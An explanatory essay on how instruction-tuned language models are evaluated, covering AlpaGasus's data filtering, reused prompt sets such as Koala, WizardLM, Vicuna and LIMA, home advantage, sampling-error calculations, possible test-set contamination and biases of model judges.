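In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether removing Alpaca's worst training examples would improve the model. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of all 52,002 examples from 0 to 5, then trained AlpaGasus on the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5.

"AlpaGasus: Training a Better Alpaca with Fewer Data" combined the Self-Instruct, WizardLM, Koala and Vicuna sets, for 730 prompts in total, because a single test set might not cover enough kinds of request. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders. A model won a prompt if it won both times, or won once and tied once.

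AlpaGasus beat Alpaca on all four sets, at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, so the main result didn't depend on which set was used. Three people also compared the larger models on 40 prompts from each set. By majority vote, they preferred AlpaGasus on 63 prompts and Alpaca on 33, with 64 ties.

Some of the other results did. The table gives two more comparisons between filtered and full training data. Each cell shows wins for the filtered data, ties, and wins for the full data.

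| Prompt set | Prompts | Alpaca's data, Llama-2-7B | Alpaca's prompts with GPT-4's answers, LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 102 / 80 / 70 | 84 / 70 / 98 |
| WizardLM | 218 | 91 / 58 / 69 | 72 / 80 / 66 |
| Koala | 180 | 70 / 59 / 51 | 64 / 44 / 72 |
| Vicuna | 80 | 33 / 17 / 30 | 35 / 30 / 15 |
| All four | 730 | 296 / 214 / 220 | 255 / 224 / 251 |

In the last column, the two models are nearly tied overall, but the model trained on the filtered data won on two sets and lost on two. The researchers could have reported a clear win if they had used only Vicuna's prompts, or a loss if they had used only the Self-Instruct prompts.

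No set consistently favoured the filtered data. When Chen and colleagues used a looser filter that kept 39,000 examples, the filtered data led on the Koala and WizardLM sets but not on the other two. When Claude 2 rather than ChatGPT rated the examples, the filtered data lost only on the WizardLM set. Much of this variation may be due to chance.

Results on the four sets also didn't show that AlpaGasus had less knowledge than Alpaca. On the MMLU exam questions, the 7-billion-parameter AlpaGasus scored 38.8% and Alpaca 40.9%, and the larger versions showed a similar gap. AlpaGasus at least matched Alpaca on 22 of WizardLM's 29 skills but did worse on the other seven, including code generation. The filter had removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of all examples. WizardLM's skill labels exposed the weakness in coding, which the total over all 218 prompts would have hidden.

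### A standard test for choosing training data

Researchers who develop methods for selecting training data have kept using this combination, often adding LIMA's 300 prompts, as Zhao and colleagues did in 2024. The table compares the combination with AlpacaEval.

| Source | AlpacaEval | AlpaGasus | With LIMA added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 252 | 252 | 252 |
| Open Assistant | 188 | – | – |
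| Koala | 156 | 180 | 180 |
| Anthropic helpfulness | 129 | – | – |
| Vicuna | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| WizardLM | – | 218 | 218 |
| LIMA | – | – | 300 |
| Total | 805 | 730 | 1,030 |

The combination is convenient because the prompts are free and a test is cheap. Judging 1,030 pairs in both orders takes 2,060 judgements, which would have cost about $28 at the GPT-4 price in AlpacaEval's documentation. Using the same prompts also makes a new method look easier to compare with earlier ones.

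Later papers often use AlpaGasus's formula too:

winning score = (wins − losses) / prompts + 1

The winning score is twice the win rate, with ties counted as half a win. A score of 1 means as many wins as losses, 2 means a win on every prompt, and 1.2 is a win rate of 60%.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning*, used all five sets with GPT-4 as the judge. They selected training examples that a model predicted less accurately after seeing a similar example, on the theory that these expose its weaknesses. Llama-2-7B trained on the top 1% of Alpaca's examples scored 1.127 against the same model trained on the full dataset, which is a win rate of about 56% if ties count as half a win. With WizardLM's training data, the top 1% scored 1.048, or about 52%.

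*What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) used the same five sets but a newer judge, GPT-4.1-mini. Han and Huang looked for training examples that, when shown to a model first, helped it with related prompts. *Uncertainty-Aware Gradient Signal-to-Noise Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used only WizardLM's 218 prompts and Vicuna's 80, which it describes as common practice. The judges were GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. The training subsets chosen by its method matched or beat random selection and an earlier method in 19 of 24 cases.

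Jiang and colleagues and Han and Huang both credit the Koala prompts to "Vu et al.", although Geng and colleagues collected them. In the reference list of Jiang and colleagues, "Vu et al." refers to an unrelated project also called Koala, a tool for measuring how much a text overlaps with pretraining data. Neither group seems to have looked closely at where the prompts came from. Researchers may be copying the combination of three sets from one paper to the next without checking how the original authors built each one.

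Both papers also report AlpacaEval results, but these are not fully independent of their results on the five sets because some of the prompts are the same. If AlpacaEval's 156 Koala prompts are all among the original 180, it shares 488 prompts with the five sets, or 61% of its total.

### Gaps that remain under new users

Most of these studies compare two models that share a base model and a pool of training data, such as one trained on all of WizardLM's examples and one trained on a tenth of them. If WizardLM's training data resembles its test prompts, both models can benefit. A selection method could still gain an advantage by keeping many prompts with several parts, since WizardLM's test set has unusually many of those. But this link is much weaker than the one between WizardLM and its own test set.

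The choice of topics is a bigger problem. Han and Huang also tested their models on GSM8K's mathematics problems. The table compares models trained on their selected tenth of the data with models trained on all of it. The second column is calculated from their winning scores.

| Training pool and base model | Selected data's score on the five sets, ties as half | GSM8K, all data | GSM8K, selected data |
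|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca's prompts with GPT-4's answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | 47.5 | 55.2 |
| Alpaca's prompts with GPT-4's answers, Mistral-7B | 63% | 18.7 | 28.5 |
| WizardLM, Llama-3.1-8B | 58% | 55.4 | 52.8 |
| WizardLM, Mistral-7B | 65% | 32.4 | 29.4 |

The selected data beat the full dataset on the prompt sets in every row. It raised mathematics scores with the first pool but lowered them with WizardLM's. The largest win on the prompts, 65%, came with a loss of 3 points on GSM8K. With WizardLM's data, all four rival selection methods in the study also beat the full dataset on the prompts and lost to it on GSM8K, with both base models.

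A researcher who relied on the five sets would have concluded that nine-tenths of WizardLM's examples did more harm than good, but some of them were evidently valuable for a user who wants help with calculations. Having new people run the test or using a newer judge did not fix this, because the prompts include too little mathematics. Pooling the sets fills some gaps, since the Vicuna questions include coding, for example. But it can't add follow-up questions when every set consists of single prompts.

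Some researchers have used other tests. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) selected 10,000 examples from WizardLM's training data and two other pools, then measured reasoning, knowledge and code generation separately. Separate scores can show a gain in one area and a loss in another, but they don't measure whether people would like the answers.

### Prompts in public since 2023

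Repeated use creates a risk that later models have trained on the prompts. Anyone can download all three sets, and AlpacaEval has republished most of Koala's prompts. Stanford CRFM also published the models' answers and ratings from HELM Instruct, so a web crawler collecting training text could pick up a Koala prompt together with GPT-4's answer.

Some prompts were public before the tests existed, because the researchers took them from sites such as Reddit and ShareGPT. People had posted the ShareGPT prompts along with ChatGPT's answers. The prompts that LIMA's researchers wrote themselves had probably not appeared online before their release.

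Direct evidence of this kind of leak exists for other tests. Lambert lists several public training datasets that contain test prompts, found by searching for shared sequences of eight words or word pieces. UltraFeedback overlaps with TruthfulQA, Evol-CodeAlpaca with HumanEval, NuminaMath with the MATH benchmark, and WildChat with safety tests. The list doesn't include the Koala, WizardLM or LIMA prompts, so it isn't evidence that those prompts leaked.

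A leak of the test prompts into training data would matter less in the data-selection studies than in a ranking of unrelated chatbots. If two models share a base model that was trained on the prompts, both can benefit, though the difference between them may shrink. When the chatbots come from different companies, only one may have been trained on the prompts. A model used as a judge may also have been trained on them, and the effect on its verdicts is hard to predict.

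Researchers could search open training datasets for all 698 prompts, but a search for eight-word sequences would miss prompts with fewer than eight words, such as Koala's "Digital transformation project plan example". They would have to look for exact copies of these, and a match might only mean that two people had asked for the same thing.

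## Home advantage and sampling error across the three sets

In all three studies, the model's developers also chose the test prompts, and those prompts had something in common with the training data. The table compares the studies using descriptions from Geng and colleagues, the 2023 version of *WizardLM*, and *LIMA*.

| | Koala | WizardLM | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 180 queries that users had posted online | 218 prompts from online projects, platforms and forums, balanced by difficulty | 230 prompts by the authors, 70 from Reddit |
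| Link to training data | Both contain queries that people posted online | Both contain many prompts that ChatGPT rates as difficult | The authors also wrote 20% of the training examples |
| Safeguard against overlap | BLEU filter with a 20% cut-off | None described | Separate groups of authors for training and test prompts |
| Raters | About 100 crowd workers | Ten annotators, then GPT-4 | Crowd workers, then GPT-4 |
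| Headline result | Better than or equal to Alpaca in 70% of cases | 12.4 points ahead of Vicuna, and ahead of ChatGPT on hard prompts | Better than or equal to GPT-4 in 43% of cases |
| Authors' admission | The test prompts resemble the training data | The test set may not represent every use | The two groups of authors had been in contact |

### Three routes to an advantage

Koala's training and test prompts came from the same kind of conversations. This may give Koala an advantage over Alpaca, which had not trained on such conversations, but it should give little or none over Vicuna, which had.

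WizardLM's training and test prompts are based on the same idea of difficulty, that a prompt is hard if it makes many demands. This could favour WizardLM even if outsiders wrote every test prompt, and a search for shared wording would not detect it. If this advantage exists, WizardLM should do better against its rivals as the difficulty rating rises.

With LIMA, the link is the circle of people who wrote the prompts, since colleagues may ask for similar things and like similar answers.

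Each test set needs a different remedy for its home advantage. Koala's developers could have taken their test queries from a website they had not used for training. WizardLM's developers could have classed a prompt as hard if strong chatbots often got it wrong, regardless of how many demands it made. LIMA's developers could have asked strangers to write all the test prompts.

### Calculating the home advantage

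A model's margin over a rival is its share of wins minus its share of losses, in percentage points. Its home advantage is then

home advantage = margin on the home set − margin over the same rival elsewhere

The subtraction removes any general difference in quality, because a better model should lead on both sets.

Koala beats Alpaca by just under 20 points on the Koala set, with nearly 50% wins and 30% losses. Geng and colleagues call the two models comparable on the Alpaca set, which suggests a margin near zero, so Koala's home advantage is roughly 20 points. WizardLM's home advantage against Vicuna is 12.4 − 3.8, or 8.6 points.

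Both figures may be too high, because the "away" set in each case was the rival's own. Suppose the home model would lead by s points on neutral prompts, gains h points on its own set, and loses r points on the rival's set. Its margins on the two sets are then s + h and s − r, and their difference is h + r, the two models' home advantages combined.

A neutral estimate of s would separate the two. The best available for Koala comes from Chatbot Arena, where its lead over Alpaca ranged from 62 to 118 rating points between May and June 2023, which corresponds to a margin of about 18 to 33 percentage points. Koala's margin on its own prompts was no larger than that, so the unusual result is the tie on the Alpaca set. By this estimate, h is between −13 and +2 points and r is between 18 and 33.

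Familiarity may not explain that tie, since Koala had trained on Alpaca's examples too. The calculation doesn't separate the effect of training on similar prompts from the effect of prompts that happen to suit a model's answers.

No comparable estimate exists for the 7-billion-parameter WizardLM and Vicuna. The 13-billion-parameter versions were about level in the Arena. If the smaller models were level too, most of the 12.4 points would be a home advantage. But AlpacaEval suggests little home advantage, because the larger WizardLM led Vicuna there by about as much as on its own prompts, relative to the gap between Alpaca and ChatGPT.

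*LIMA* combines the results for all 300 prompts, so home advantage can't be calculated by comparing the 70 from Reddit with the other 230.

### The error in a margin

Even a fair set of prompts is only a sample, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different margin. We can estimate how different by scoring each prompt +1 if the model wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a tie. The average score over n prompts is the margin, w − l, where w is the share of wins and l is the share of losses.

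The variance of the scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Wins and losses both square to 1 and ties to 0, so the average of the squares is w + l. The variance for one prompt is therefore w + l − (w − l)². If the prompts are independent and each has one judgement, averaging over n of them divides the variance by n. The standard error is the square root of the result:

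SE = √[(w + l − (w − l)²) / n]

In about 95% of samples, the margin falls within 1.96 standard errors of the value that an unlimited supply of similar prompts would give. Ties reduce the standard error because they add nothing to w + l.

WizardLM beat ChatGPT on 28.0% of the 218 prompts and lost on 40.8%, a difference of −12.8 points. The variance is 0.688 − 0.128², or 0.672, so the standard error is √(0.672/218), or 5.55 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 10.9 points.

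The published percentages suggest that each prompt received one judgement, although there were ten annotators. They match whole numbers of prompts, with 61 wins and 89 losses against ChatGPT and 90 wins and 63 losses against Vicuna. With 218 prompts, only about one in five percentages with one decimal place corresponds to a whole number of prompts, so four matches are unlikely to be a coincidence. Either the annotators divided the prompts among themselves or the researchers combined their rankings into one verdict. The 3.8-point lead on Vicuna's 80 prompts also fits, since it amounts to three prompts.

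The table applies the formula to the main human comparisons. It assumes that ties were as common on Vicuna's prompts as on WizardLM's.

| Comparison | Prompts | Margin | Give or take | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala vs Alpaca, Koala set | 180 | about 20 | 12.7 | 7 to 33 |
| WizardLM vs Vicuna, WizardLM set | 218 | 12.4 | 11.0 | 1 to 23 |
| WizardLM vs Vicuna, Vicuna set | 80 | 3.8 | 18.3 | −15 to 22 |
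| WizardLM vs ChatGPT, WizardLM set | 218 | −12.8 | 10.9 | −24 to −2 |
| LIMA vs Alpaca 65B | 300 | 27 | 9.6 | 17 to 37 |
| LIMA vs text-davinci-003 | 300 | 9 | 10.0 | −1 to 19 |
| LIMA vs Bard | 300 | −9 | 9.7 | −19 to 1 |
| LIMA vs Claude | 300 | −30 | 9.4 | −39 to −21 |
| LIMA vs GPT-4 | 300 | −39 | 8.8 | −48 to −30 |

LIMA's win over Alpaca and its losses to Claude and GPT-4 are far too large to be explained by sampling error. The confidence interval for WizardLM's lead over Vicuna on WizardLM's own prompts barely excludes zero. *LIMA* reports that its model outperforms text-davinci-003, but the crowd workers' judgments don't quite rule out a tie.

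The headline 43% is a win-or-tie rate, so its standard error is √[p(1 − p)/n], which gives a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points either way. Even at the top of this range, crowd workers would have rated LIMA's answer as good as GPT-4's or better on fewer than half of the prompts.

### WizardLM's lead on hard prompts

WizardLM's best-known result was its lead over ChatGPT on the hard prompts, 42.9% to 35.0%. Even if all 218 prompts had been hard, the margin of error on this 7.9-point lead would have been 11.7 points, so the result would have been compatible with no lead.

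The real error is 21.7 points, nearly twice as large, because only 63 prompts in the test file, *WizardLM testset*, have a difficulty rating of 8 or more. The whole-number counts closest to the reported result are 27 wins, 22 losses and 14 ties. The true margin could plausibly be anywhere from a 14-point deficit to a 30-point lead. If the two models were equally good, the 49 prompts with a winner would split at least this unevenly more than half the time.

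The 63 prompts are also not fully independent. One of them, a request to define two styles of programming, appears twice, with ratings of 9 and 8. Six others ask about the significance of something in a famous work, and WizardLM's lead is only five prompts. If those six always had the same winner, the error would grow to about 26 points.

Small differences in the ratings also decide which prompts count as hard. The file has two versions of a multiple-choice question about which of four substances is most toxic. One is rated 6 and the other 8, so only the second counts as hard.

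The evidence for a difference between hard and easier prompts is stronger than the evidence for WizardLM's lead on the hard ones. On the other 155 prompts, WizardLM had about 34 wins and 67 losses, a margin of −21 percentage points. Its margin on the hard prompts was 29 points higher, give or take 25. The shared notion of difficulty could explain this, as could the smaller share of mathematics and code among the hard prompts. The researchers also compared several groups of prompts with several rivals, so at least one contrast was more likely to look large by chance.

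### The error in the home advantage

A home advantage is the difference between two margins, so it contains the errors of both. For independent sets of prompts, the variances add up:

SE(home advantage) = √[SE(home)² + SE(away)²]

For WizardLM against Vicuna, the standard errors are 5.6 points on the home set and 9.4 on Vicuna's, or 10.9 combined. The home advantage is 8.6 points, with a margin of error of 21 points (about two standard errors). This margin depends little on the share of ties on Vicuna's prompts. It would be about 25 points with no ties and about 19 with ties on half of the prompts.

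The data are therefore consistent with anything from a 13-point home disadvantage to a 30-point advantage. Each test set would have needed about 720 prompts for an 8.6-point difference to be distinguishable from zero, and nearly 1,500 for an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of that size.

Koala's 20 points have a margin of error of about 18, if ties were equally common on both sets. That range barely excludes zero, and it would include zero if Koala had led by just a few points on the Alpaca set, a result that could still count as "comparable".

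Separate results for LIMA's Reddit prompts would have had the same weakness. With only 70 Reddit prompts to compare with the other 230, the error in LIMA's home advantage over Alpaca would have been about 23 points, so only a very large advantage would have been detectable.

### Several ratings per prompt

Suppose k people judge each prompt. Their verdicts are not independent, because they see the same two answers. If ρ is the correlation between two people's verdicts on a prompt, the standard error becomes

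SE = √[(w + l − (w − l)²) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / (nk)]

If raters always agree, ρ is 1 and extra ratings of the same prompt add no information. Ten ratings of one prompt are as informative as one rating for each of ten prompts when the raters' verdicts are unrelated, in which case ρ is 0.

The 2024 version of *WizardLM* reports chance-corrected agreement (kappa) above 0.6 among its annotators. If we take 0.6 as a rough value for ρ, ten ratings per prompt would reduce the error in the comparison with ChatGPT from 10.9 points to 8.7. Treating the 2,180 ratings as independent prompts would give 3.4 points, which is much too small. Even with unlimited raters, the error would fall only to 8.4. For the hard prompts, ten ratings each would still leave an error of 17 points around a lead of 7.9.

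Adding raters reduces sampling error only a little because most of the variation comes from the prompts. A research group with money for 2,000 ratings would learn more from 2,000 prompts with one rating each than from 200 prompts with ten each.

The answers also vary between samples. In 2023, the WizardLM researchers generated theirs at a temperature of 1, which lets a model give quite different answers to the same prompt. The LIMA study used one answer per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. Sampling several answers per prompt would reduce this part of the error, but not the part that comes from the choice of prompts.

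None of these formulas includes variation from training. The 2024 version of *WizardLM* reports that the 13-billion-parameter model's score on the 218 prompts, as a percentage of ChatGPT's, rose from 88.2 to 88.5 and then 89.1 over the last half of the final pass through the training data. The model led Vicuna by 2.2 points, so the choice of when to stop training could change its score by nearly half that lead.

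### Problems that remain with more prompts

If the WizardLM test set had contained 21,800 prompts collected in the same way, the sampling error in the comparison with ChatGPT on such prompts would have fallen from 10.9 points to 1.1. Any home advantage would have remained, because the additional prompts would suit WizardLM just as much as the first 218 did.

Limited rater expertise also causes an error that more prompts don't fix. Suppose two chatbots do equally well on 80 of every 100 prompts, and on the other 20 the first answers correctly and the second doesn't. Raters who notice only half of the second chatbot's errors will report a lead of 10 points instead of 20. Adding prompts would only narrow the margin of error around 10.

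LIMA led text-davinci-003 by 9 points when crowd workers judged the responses and by 31 when GPT-4 did. Each margin has an error of about 10 points, but both come from the same prompts, so much of the error from the choice of prompts cancels out when the margins are compared. The crowd workers and GPT-4 evidently applied different standards, or one of them was less careful, and a longer test would not show which to trust.

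### Model judges in 2023

Zheng and colleagues measured several of these preferences in the model judges of 2023. In the order-swapping test for position bias described earlier, GPT-3.5 wrote both answers. To test whether the judges preferred longer answers, they took 23 answers with numbered lists, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer.

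| Judge | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer | Preferred the padded list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude-v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% | 91.3% |

GPT-4 was the least biased of the three on both tests. The position test exaggerates the problem for most comparisons because both answers came from the same model, and even people might have struggled to choose between them. The padding test used only 23 answers. GPT-4 failed on two of them, which is compatible with a true failure rate between 2% and 27%.

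The padding test is also narrow, because real long answers seldom repeat themselves so obviously. *InspectorRAGet* (2024), which re-examined the MT-Bench votes, found that answer length correlated strongly with winning, whether the judges were human experts or GPT-4. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude usually wrote the longer answer and won, while LLaMA and Alpaca usually wrote the shorter one and lost. Part of a judge's preference for length may therefore be a sensible preference for better models, though the correlation doesn't show how large that part is.

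Zheng and colleagues also compared each judge model's verdicts with human verdicts to see whether it favoured its own answers. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher with GPT-4 as the judge than with human judges, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher with Claude-v1 as the judge. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers considered the result inconclusive.

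LIMA's results don't settle the question either. With ties counted as half a win, LIMA scored 4 points lower against GPT-4 when GPT-4 was the judge than when crowd workers were. But with GPT-4 as judge, LIMA's score also fell by 9.5 points against Claude and 5.5 against Bard, and it rose by 10 points or more against text-davinci-003 and Alpaca. Every score was further from 50% than it was with crowd workers, and on the same side. A judge more decisive than the crowd would produce this pattern even if it didn't favor its own answers.

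A 10-point bias would be about as large as the sampling error on 218 prompts, but nine times the sampling error on 21,800 prompts.

### Newer model judges

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) ran similar tests on five models released in 2024 and 2025. It paired answers that a fair judge should call a tie, such as the same text with and without markdown, the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and lists. Each bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge preferred one kind of answer minus the share on which it preferred the other. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the judge chose the same kind every time.

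| Judge | Markdown over plain text | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

These scores are win-minus-loss margins, so the same error formula applies. The length test had 50 pairs, which gives an error of up to about 0.28. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama clearly prefer longer answers, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be chance, and so could Gemini 2.5 Flash's for longer ones. The longer answers were padded versions about 2.8 times as long. When the shorter answer was missing its end, all five judges chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

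The preference for formatting is the largest bias in the study. In a small check of 30 pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. Every model judge except GPT-4o chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. This is a reason to suspect that tidy lists gave answers an advantage with model judges in the 2023 studies, although nobody ran this test on the original GPT-4.

Soumik also found almost no position bias, with scores of 0.04 or less, and suggests that better instruction tuning has removed it. The evidence for this is weak, because he tested for it with pairs of identical answers. Zheng and colleagues report that their 2023 judges also called identical answers a tie every time, yet those judges often changed their verdicts on answers that were merely similar.

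Other results suggest that order still matters. In Soumik's experiments, judging each pair in both orders raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with people by 4.7 percentage points, though some of that gain may come from calling more ties. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that handle both images and text. Some changed their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and as a group they were more sensitive to length than to order. They also tended to give their own answers higher marks.

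### WizardLM's alternating answer order

Putting WizardLM's answer first only on odd-numbered prompts works well for GPT-4's total marks. Zheng and colleagues' figures imply that a model whose answer always comes first could gain up to 25 points, the difference between 30% and 5%. With alternation, WizardLM would gain 25 points on 109 prompts and lose 25 on the other 109, so the two would cancel out. A random order would usually put one model first more often, so the gains and losses would cancel only approximately.

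The order of the answers is also reasonably well balanced within the smaller groups of prompts. WizardLM's answer appeared first on 33 of the 63 hard prompts and second on 30, so a 25-point bias toward the first answer would add only about 1 point to its margin. Because the file lists prompts on the same skill together, the counts for the two orders differ by at most one within any skill. That difference can still matter for the smallest groups, such as philosophy, where WizardLM's answer appeared second on the only prompt, number 218.

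Alternating the order of the answers cancels GPT-4's bias towards the first one on average, but the bias still adds noise, because a prompt that should be a tie can count as a win for whichever model's answer came first. If GPT-4's verdicts were as unstable as in Zheng and colleagues' test and it otherwise called no ties, judging both orders would have cut the sampling error by about a fifth. The 218 extra judgements would have cost about $3 at the price in AlpacaEval's documentation.
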